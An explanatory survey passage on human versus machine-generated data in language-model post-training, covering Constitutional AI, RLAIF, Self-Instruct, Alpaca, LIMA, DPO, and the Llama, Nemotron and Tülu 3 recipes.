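In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A feedback model, usually one with no post-training, receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers as options A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each letter instead of just the winner. If q is its probability for A, the reward model learns by lowering

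loss = − [ q log P(A preferred) + (1 − q) log P(B preferred) ]

When q is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.1 points ahead, the same gap as if three in four human labelers had chosen A. These graded labels worked much better than recording only a winner. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the researchers had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the trained assistant from giving extreme answers.

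Anthropic then combined the machine's harmlessness comparisons with human helpfulness comparisons, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

| | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative prompts for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Principles | 32 | 0 |
| Comparisons for testing the models | 18,409 | 0 |

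People made 43% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model, and they wrote the worked examples that showed the models how to critique, revise and compare. The paper's claim to have used no human labels for harm is accurate, but it doesn't cover helpfulness, which Anthropic was also training for.

Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness. Some of this advantage may have come from a change in instructions rather than from the machine-generated labels. Anthropic had collected the human labels under the old instructions, while the new instructions told the workers testing the finished models to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an equally harmless evasion. With too much training, the assistant also began telling people who had asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued,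 and cared for".

### Human and machine labels on the same answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine labels on the same pairs of answers, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers, at Google, took OpenAI's public comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless chat answers, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged the results.

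The order of the summaries affected PaLM 2 Large's choices. In 18% of pairs, it picked the same position even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

| Human raters' verdict | Trained on machine labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the fine-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
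| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Chat answer more helpful than the fine-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Chat answer harmless (fine-tuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on machine labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness.

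This is good evidence that machine labels could replace human ones for these tasks, even though the two kinds of label often disagreed. Reward models trained on machine labels predicted people's choices less accurately in all three tasks. For helpfulness, their accuracy was 67.8%, against 76.0% for those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of prompting the machine labeler for summaries. Raters preferred the summaries from the model trained with the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) 59% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor guide to how good the model trained with it will be.

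Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, based on list prices for GPT-4 and Google's annotation service. At those rates, labeling the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with a machine and $62,000 with people. The human estimate excludes the cost of training workers and would be higher for experts.

The experiment still required a good deal of human work. The researchers chose the machine labeler's prompts by checking its answers against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task, and they needed about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate the method. PaLM 2 Large had already gone through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

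AI feedback can improve a model even when the labeler is no stronger than the model it trains, so the gains do not all come from copying a better model. For helpful chat, a small PaLM 2 model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. Ordinary raters can judge a short summary or a chat reply, but for medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard.

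Later developers kept using models as labelers and extended their use from preference labels to evaluation and then to grading with rubrics, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They dropped the division of labour in *Constitutional AI*, in which people judged helpfulness and a model judged harm. Anthropic still pays for human comparisons in 2026, while also training its models towards a constitution. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from adding machine labels to a full set of human ones. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats machine labels as a cheap but biased substitute for human judgment, and describes recent work that uses a small number of good human labels to correct a large number of machine labels.

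### Instructions and answers written by a model

Supervised fine-tuning added to the expense of comparisons because it needed instructions and example answers. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write its own. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. GPT-3 was then given eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two it had written earlier, and continued the list. It also identified which of the new tasks were classification tasks. For most tasks it wrote an input and then the answer, but for classification it wrote the possible labels first, because otherwise it tended to produce inputs that all had the same label.

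The program threw out any instruction that overlapped too closely with an existing one, along with obviously broken examples. That left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of these and found that only 58% of the answers were correct.

Fine-tuning on this material still greatly improved GPT-3. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks, which scores answers by their overlap with a reference answer. An early version of InstructGPT, which had only had supervised fine-tuning on human examples, scored 40.8. On 252 new tasks closer to everyday use, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT. Later versions of InstructGPT did better than both. Because so many answers in the training data were wrong, much of what GPT-3 learned was probably how to respond to an instruction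 at all. The gains levelled off after about 16,000 instructions.

A few months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 tasks but used a different model to write the data. Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, produced 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, or about a cent per example. The Stanford team then used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, in three hours for less than $100. In a blind test, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. However, Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

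### Style copies more easily than ability

Results like these led many people to think that small open models would soon catch up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of this material.

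Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the answers from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more imitation data did not.

The researchers measured style separately. On prompts where ChatGPT had used a list, base LLaMA used one 13% of the time and the imitator trained on the most data used one 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used one 83% of the time when it answered the same prompts again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for base LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. Raters without the right expertise, or without time to check, could easily mistake this style for knowledge.

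Ability did transfer when the data was narrow. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. It scored 15 after training on the general conversations, but 27 after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so some of these changes may come from the form of the answers and not from what the model knows. The study tried only plain fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, and Gudibande and colleagues note that using ChatGPT to compare answers for reinforcement learning might have worked better.

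Developers still use models to write training data, and now often use their own. Models trained to copy a much stronger model's general conversation did not match it, despite hopes that they would.

### How distillation hides human labels

Training one model on another's output is called distillation, with the first as the student and the second as the teacher. It passes on the effect of the teacher's human labels but not the labels themselves. At the optimum that Ziegler and colleagues gave for RLHF, the teacher's probability for each answer includes the factor e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. The student learns by lowering

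loss = − average of log π_S(y | x), over answers y that the teacher writes

and this is lowest when the student's probabilities π_S equal the teacher's. They then include the factor e^(r/β), although the student's developer never sees r or the comparisons behind it.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and three in four labelers prefer the first. RLHF with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 1 turns this model into a teacher that gives the first answer 75% of the time. If a student model trains on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, about 750 will be the first answer, and the student will learn roughly the same split. The student's developer would report collecting no human comparisons, even though the split came from the labelers' preferences.

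Two experiments show that a model can benefit from human feedback given to another model. Wang and colleagues kept their machine-written instructions but had the answers rewritten by a version of InstructGPT trained with human feedback. GPT-3 did 10% better after training on these answers than after training on its own. The gain can't all be attributed to human labels, because the teacher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, such as having more training data. Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT without collecting any labels for harm. The models became less toxic and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. The researchers recommend imitation for this purpose when a developer has a strong base model but wants to avoid paying for annotation.

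| Project | What people supplied to it | Who wrote the answers | Earlier human work behind those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | GPT-3, a base model | Pre-training text |
| Alpaca | The same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | Pre-training text and human feedback |
| Gudibande and colleagues, general imitation | Prompts from ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | Pre-training text and human feedback |

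Self-Instruct and Alpaca use the same number of human labels per model, but Alpaca would also be worse without whatever labels OpenAI collected for text-davinci-003, the teacher model that generated its training data. Outsiders cannot add those labels to Alpaca's total because the teacher's training data is private. Adding them would also be misleading when comparing several models, since the same labels would be counted again for every student trained on that teacher's outputs. The student's developer also inherits the teacher's labelling decisions and cannot revisit them.

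Not all machine-written data depends on hidden human labels in this way. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) did not use a stronger model to write answers. For answers, they used web documents that people had written for other purposes. They fine-tuned LLaMA on a small set of examples, then used it to generate an instruction for each document and select the best pairs for further training. On a public leaderboard, the model produced after two rounds beat all other LLaMA-based models that had not used distillation.

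### A thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also drew on writing from the web, but relied on careful selection instead of machine-written text. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wanted the prompts to be varied and the answers to have a consistent, helpful style.

| Source | Examples | What people contributed |
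|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | Users' questions, answers and votes |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Articles that volunteers wrote and moderated |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | Users' stories, which the researchers picked by hand |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | Existing tasks, some of them lightly edited |
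| The researchers | 200 | New prompts and answers |

The count of 1,000 examples doesn't reflect how much human judgment went into them. Each Stack Exchange answer had to be the highest-rated reply to its question and have a score of at least 10, so users had cast at least 4,000 votes in favour of the 400 answers, giving the researchers free human preference labels. In a smaller test with 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, training on examples that hadn't been filtered for quality and style led to a score half a point lower on a six-point scale than training on filtered ones. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples made no difference. ChatGPT graded both tests.

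Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that the researchers had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Both started from the same base model, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that training on a few good examples can work better than training on many mediocre ones.

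Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Part of their evidence comes from ten test conversations. LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns when its training set contained no dialogues, and in one of 46 after the researchers added 30 dialogues.

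### How far the claim holds

The human evaluation doesn't support a claim that broad. None of the models LIMA was tested against was a LLaMA model trained with human comparisons, so the test doesn't show how much those comparisons would have added. Most of the test prompts came from the researchers, and of 50 that they examined closely, 43 resembled a training example in format. Raters also reward a confident style even when the content is wrong, as the imitation study had just found.

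In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this last problem. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% of new problems right, and the mathematics-trained copy got 46.5%. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it rated the LIMA-trained copy's answer better 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy's answer better 0.24% of the time.

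They also varied the number of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling up to 7,500, the most they had. Accuracy followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. All three authors then worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the conclusion, but they scored the answers against public benchmarks.

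A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the extra mathematics examples only drew out ability that Llama 3 already had. The original wording doesn't settle this, because it never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model θ

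The program may contain training examples, changes to the model's weights or a prompt, all compressed as far as possible. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which set an upper limit on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance out of a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training the same performance needed a program several orders of magnitude shorter.

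On this account, Zhou and colleagues were right that pre-training puts high performance within reach, but post-training contributes substantially by making that performance easy to use. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites further evidence for part of their view, in findings that post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and its stylistic words. These results don't show that the human work is small, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the finished program and not the effort of finding it, much as LIMA's count of 1,000 examples omits the search through Stack Exchange.

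LIMA also had practical weaknesses. Its training set contained 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA suggested a drug and began explaining how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that writing training examples like theirs takes effort that is hard to scale up.

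Developers still emphasize varied, carefully filtered examples, but most follow fine-tuning with other kinds of training. Olmo 3, for instance, went through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

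## Human and synthetic data in published recipes, 2023 to 2024

LIMA and Self-Instruct show what a small team can do with few human labels. It is harder to find out what companies with large budgets chose to buy. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, as of November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, had released its post-training data. But Meta, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI published four reports in 2023 and 2024 that are detailed enough to compare. In all four, models took over most of the writing. The developers differed more over who should compare the responses.

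### Meta stops buying example answers

*Llama 2* (2023) describes the post-training of Meta's second family of open models. The team began with public collections of instructions and answers. The model improved notably when they replaced millions of those examples with several thousand that contractors wrote, a result they compare to LIMA's. The contractors wrote both the instruction and the answer, for example a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements and the poem itself. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 of these examples.

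The researchers checked 180 human-written answers against the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often as good, so they stopped collecting written answers and moved the effort into having people compare answers. They also noted that contractors varied in skill, and that the model learned to reproduce their worst answers along with their best. When comparing, however, people can judge an answer they could never have written. The researchers concluded that supervised data "may no longer be the gold standard."

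Meta checked only 180 examples, and it also found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models. The result of the check applies to the contractors Meta hired in 2023 and the ordinary chat requests they wrote. It is weak evidence about what a specialist could have added in a difficult field.

### Why the comparisons had to be fresh

For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. The contractor also recorded whether the winner was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the recorded strength of preference, which the usual Bradley–Terry formula ignores:

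loss = − log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The margin m is larger for clearer preferences. If the chosen answer scores 1.1 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.29 with no margin and 0.64 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Meta gathered them in weekly batches, and each batch led to a better reward model and then a better chat model. The old comparisons no longer represented the better chat model's answers well, so Meta collected new comparisons between the latest model's answers before training the next version.

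Meta trained five versions this way. For most of them it used rejection sampling instead of InstructGPT-style reinforcement learning. The current model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. These replaced the contractors' answers as training examples, but human comparisons still shaped the choice indirectly, because the reward model was trained on them. At first, each version learned only from the answers of the version before it, and the third became worse at rhyming. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

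The reward models were still improving when Meta stopped. Yet the helpfulness model, which was trained on the contractors' choices, predicted those choices only 63% of the time on Meta's own test pairs. Its accuracy was 81% where the contractor had called the winner significantly better and 55% where the difference was negligible, which means much of the error came from pairs that people also found hard to tell apart. GPT-4, one of the strongest models available in mid-2023, scored 59% on the same test when Meta asked it to choose the better answer. That lower score doesn't prove that GPT-4's labels would have produced a worse assistant, because Lee and colleagues had found such accuracy to be a poor predictor of the final result.

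### Comparisons without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization*, which a Stanford team published two months before *Llama 2*, reaches the objective of RLHF with a loss as simple as that of fine-tuning. The derivation starts from that penalised objective, in which the model π maximises the average, over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the score, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty for leaving it. Now define another model, π*:

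π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, so the probabilities of π* add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Putting this back into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × average of log [ π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. So π* is the best possible model, the one Ziegler and colleagues described.

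This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can add up a term for every possible answer to find Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and β log Z(x) is the same for any two answers to one prompt. It cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [ π*(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log [ π*(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ] )

The score r has disappeared. The remaining step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of π* and fit it to the recorded choices:

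loss = − log σ( β log [ π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ] − β log [ π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ] )

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. The prediction rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. For the prediction to reach 75%, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has to change about 60,000-fold, the same change as at the optimum of RLHF with the same β. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the whole change came from a chosen answer of 284 tokens, each token would need to become only about 4% more likely.

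The method, usually called DPO, thus removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still needs comparisons. Every term of the loss refers to an answer that a person or a machine chose or rejected, and the Stanford team's outline begins by having people label pairs of answers. In one respect DPO relies more on these comparisons, because it has no separate reward model to score new answers and so learns only from the pairs already collected.

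DPO is attractive because it uses less compute than reinforcement learning. In a test reported in *Tulu 3*, reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and reached a similar average score. The researchers had done little to tune reinforcement learning, and they say more effort might have improved it.

### Llama 3 and the human comparison

Meta used both DPO and a reward model to train Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. The latest chat model then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected one for fine-tuning. Each round ended with DPO, which mainly used the newest comparisons because the answers in them were most like the current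 model's.

An annotator held a conversation with the models and chose between two answers at every turn. Meta discarded pairs in which the chosen answer was only slightly or marginally better. Annotators could then improve the chosen answer, by editing it or by telling the model what to change, and the edited answer ranked above the chosen and rejected ones. A single turn could therefore supply a prompt, a comparison and a corrected answer, and Meta could reuse the prompt for model-written answers in later rounds. As the model improved, Meta asked annotators for harder prompts in the areas where the model still lagged.

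Most of the fine-tuning answers came from models and needed considerable cleaning. Early batches were full of emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The researchers scored every example with the reward model and also had Llama 3 rate it. The two methods often disagreed, so the researchers kept examples that either one rated highly. Keeping only code to which an earlier version of Llama 3 gave full marks lowered benchmark results, because the filter mostly removed answers to difficult prompts. The researchers had to revise some of the hardest examples until they passed.

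For programming alone, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. Training on answers from the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, improved the smaller models a good deal, but training the largest model on its own answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. Its own solutions became useful once Meta ran them through automatic tests and had the model fix the ones that failed.

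How much people contributed depended on the skill. They contributed almost nothing to the data for very long documents, which are too tedious to read and annotate. In the fine-tuning data for languages other than English, 2.4% of examples came from linguists and native speakers, 18.8% were model answers to human prompts, and the rest came from existing datasets and translated reasoning problems. People contributed more to tool use, such as searching the web or running code. Meta relied on annotators to judge each step of a conversation by choosing between two messages, or repairing one if both were bad. Picking the best of many samples did not improve results on its tool benchmarks. Meta first used synthetic examples to teach the model the basics, so that annotators had less to correct. The annotators then moved from single tool calls to tasks with several steps.

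As its models improved, Meta therefore replaced some human work and moved people to skills the models had yet to learn. The report gives the make-up of the comparisons (82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% other languages) but no total, so it doesn't show how much work people did.

### Twenty thousand human items at Nvidia

Nvidia relied much less on people. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training, and that people annotated only about 20,000 items. Half of these were used for fine-tuning, and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, was used to train the reward model. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this approach because it offered the finished models for generating synthetic data and sells the processors this work runs on. It published the reward model and the human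 preference data, so others can check the result.

HelpSteer2 trains a reward model to predict five separate ratings for an answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of the five gives the overall score. OpenAI and Meta instead used comparisons between answers. Nvidia found that training on separate ratings was better than training on pairs at distinguishing helpfulness from length.

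Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote the first prompts. It listed broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each, and then made the questions more specific. A model then wrote three-turn conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the reward model filtered out the poor ones. For preference data, several models answered the same prompt. If the prompt had a known answer or a checkable instruction, a program picked the preferred response.

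Most prompts had neither. At first Nvidia had a language model compare the answers in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts. It later switched to its own reward model, which chose correctly in 87% of a benchmark's difficult chat pairs, compared with 54% for the language model and 50% for guessing. Ten thousand human-rated items helped produce a judge that could sort hundreds of thousands of machine-written answers. It is uncertain how much of the advantage came from the ratings, because the reward model was also built on Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter base model.

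Nvidia then repeated the process with its own newly trained model in place of Mixtral. The new model already outperformed Mixtral, its teacher, because it started from a stronger base model.

Nvidia also used the reward model in preference training. DPO doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer is, so it can teach a model to avoid an answer that was nearly as good. Nvidia's variant, reward-aware preference optimization, trains the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss towards the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. After three passes, the share of prompts on which the model followed checkable instructions rose from 61.7% to 79.9%.

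The 98% figure fits the published sizes of the training sets: about 800,000 examples for coding, 200,000 for general fine-tuning, and 160,000 and 300,000 for two stages of preference training. If these sets don't overlap, the 20,000 human items are 1.4% of the total. Without the coding examples, the same 20,000 items would be about 3%. The 20,000 figure also omits other human contributions. Nvidia took prompts from real users' conversations, answer keys from existing mathematics datasets, and human-annotated questions about documents from another group. The figure also excludes any labels Mistral had collected for Mixtral.

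### Tülu 3 and a model as the judge

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 used no new human comparisons. The team released all the data, so readers can analyze the recipe in a way they can't analyze the others. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, treat it as one of the standard open recipes of 2024, with fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Lambert is also the first author of the Tülu 3 report.

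The fine-tuning set has 939,344 prompts. Some came with human-written answers, including 9,500 that paid experts wrote for No Robots and 7,132 that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. Another 100,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-4. To fill gaps, the team used GPT-4o to generate mathematics problems, programming tasks and instructions with precise constraints. They varied the results by asking for problems suited to a particular persona, such as a machine learning researcher, from a list of about 250,000. For the constrained instructions, the researchers wrote 33 examples by hand, from which GPT-4o generated 29,980.

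For most of the preference data, four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt, and some pairs included an answer from Tülu itself. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a randomly picked lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. This gave 354,192 pairs in all, though neither model size was trained on all of them. The choice of judge made little difference in a trial with 10,000 prompts, where five judges led to average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

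The supply of prompts mattered more. Adding new prompts improved performance, but building extra pairs from the same 64,000 prompts, up to 383,000 pairs, gave no overall improvement. People no longer did the labelling in this recipe, but their requests were still useful. Removing the WildChat conversations from fine-tuning cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a GPT-4 model, from 12.4% to 7.5%.

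The researchers also took prompts from three existing preference datasets, including Nvidia's HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and labels for them. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. The new answers came from stronger models, so the improvement isn't evidence that GPT-4o judges answers better than people do.

A comparison with Meta is more informative, because Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on the team's twelve benchmarks and Meta's model averaged 74.1. The whole lead comes from AlpacaEval (49.8 against 33.4) and a set of safety tests (88.3 against 76.5). On the other ten benchmarks, the two models are about level on average. The Tülu team had also tuned its recipe on these benchmarks. Even so, matching Meta's model without buying any human comparisons is a strong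 result for machine labels on skills that benchmarks measure. The scores don't show which model the people Meta was trying to please would have preferred. GPT-4o, the judge, had also been through OpenAI's post-training, so its labels may reflect earlier human labels.

Liu, Wu and colleagues at the chip company AMD later used Tülu 3's instruction-following examples to train a small open model, described in *Instella* (2025). They describe its DPO stage as alignment with human preferences and report using 760 million tokens of preference data, a figure that can't be converted into a number of judgements.

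### The four recipes side by side

| Recipe | Human demonstrations | Human comparisons | Synthetic items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus public datasets | No total; the model's own best answers |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | "Small amounts", no total | No total | Over 2.7 million for code; no overall total |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | About 10,000 | About 10,000 items rated on five qualities | About 1 million fine-tuning examples; 160,000 and 300,000 preference pairs |
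| *Tulu 3* | At least 16,632, reused from public datasets | 0 | At least 284,919 fine-tuning examples; 354,192 preference pairs |

The units vary most in the column for human comparisons. Meta's figure for Llama 2 is the number of choices between two answers, in conversations that average about four turns. Nvidia's is the number of items with five ratings, which carry more information than a simple choice. Neither can be compared directly with InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings, each of which contains several pairs.

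Meta and Nvidia paid for new demonstrations, while the Tülu figure covers demonstrations that other projects had already paid for or received from volunteers. That figure is a minimum, since other public datasets in the mix may also contain human answers.

The synthetic column mixes very different kinds of data. A conversation that passed automatic tests counts as one item, and so does a pair of answers rated by GPT-4o. Nvidia's two preference sets may share examples, so adding their totals could count some twice.

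Sources can report different sizes for the same dataset. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons between summaries, but Meta lists OpenAI's public summary data at 176,625, presumably because the release contains more than the original training set. Meta also trained its Llama 2 reward models partly on about 1.5 million public comparisons, of which over a million came from Stack Exchange and 33,139 were synthetic.

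### Lambert's two trends

In August 2024, before Tülu 3 came out, Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the reports on Llama 3.1 and Nemotron and one from Apple showed a new standard recipe. Developers, he wrote, now trained in several rounds, filtered heavily, had models write the example answers and used human work only for preference data. He quoted Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, as saying he would put "100%" of his data budget into preferences.

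A month later, Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* described two opposing trends. More developers were using RLHF, and using it more heavily, which increased the demand for labels. But models were also doing more of the labelling and writing, so people played a smaller part in each project. Lambert expected the second trend to overtake the first eventually but didn't claim to know when. He thought that the market for written instructions was already shrinking, but that developers still needed people for preferences and evaluation.

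The table supports his claim about human-written demonstrations. Meta bought 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 and described the human-curated part of Llama 3's fine-tuning data as small. But his statement that only preference data remained human is too strong, because Nvidia used about 10,000 items of human data for fine-tuning, and Meta still paid for multilingual examples, mathematics problems and corrected steps in tool use.

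The table can't show whether developers are collecting more or fewer human comparisons. Three developers with different budgets and aims don't form a trend, and the only two recipes from the same company can't be compared because the total for Llama 3 is missing. Suppose Meta had again bought 1.4 million comparisons. Counted with just the 2.7 million synthetic code examples, they would make up about a third of the items, a much smaller share than for Llama 2, even though people had done just as much work. The human share can therefore fall whether the amount of human labelling grows, shrinks or stays the same.

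The table also does not measure how heavily developers used RLHF. Lambert counted rounds of preference training (five for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron), but a round has no fixed size. He also estimated, from the Llama 2 figures and industry rumours, that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model. If that paid for 1.4 million comparisons, each would have cost $7 to $14, compared with the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues assumed for judging a short summary. The number of comparisons is a guess and the spending is partly rumour, so this is only a rough indication that a comparison costs far more when it involves a long conversation and the annotator has to invent the prompt.

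Teams that buy data also don't always benefit from it. Lambert bought human preference data while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It came in batches over six weeks, and his team wasn't ready to turn it into meaningful gains on its tests. He thought millions of dollars' worth of such data had probably never reached a finished model.

He saw reasons why demand for human data might fall and reasons why it might last. Companies would rather buy processors than manage contractors if the results were equal, and vendors could no longer guarantee that their "human" data hadn't come from a chatbot. But human data still cost little compared with computing, and harder tasks required experts, whose work costs more. He argued that demand would last as long as there were tasks that experts could do reliably and models couldn't.

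In *Lecture 7* of his later course on post-training, Lambert argues that synthetic data worked only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable to write or check it. This explanation fits Meta's change of method between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It fits Nvidia's first round less well, because Nvidia used Mixtral, which was weaker than GPT-4, though it replaced Mixtral as soon as it had a better model.

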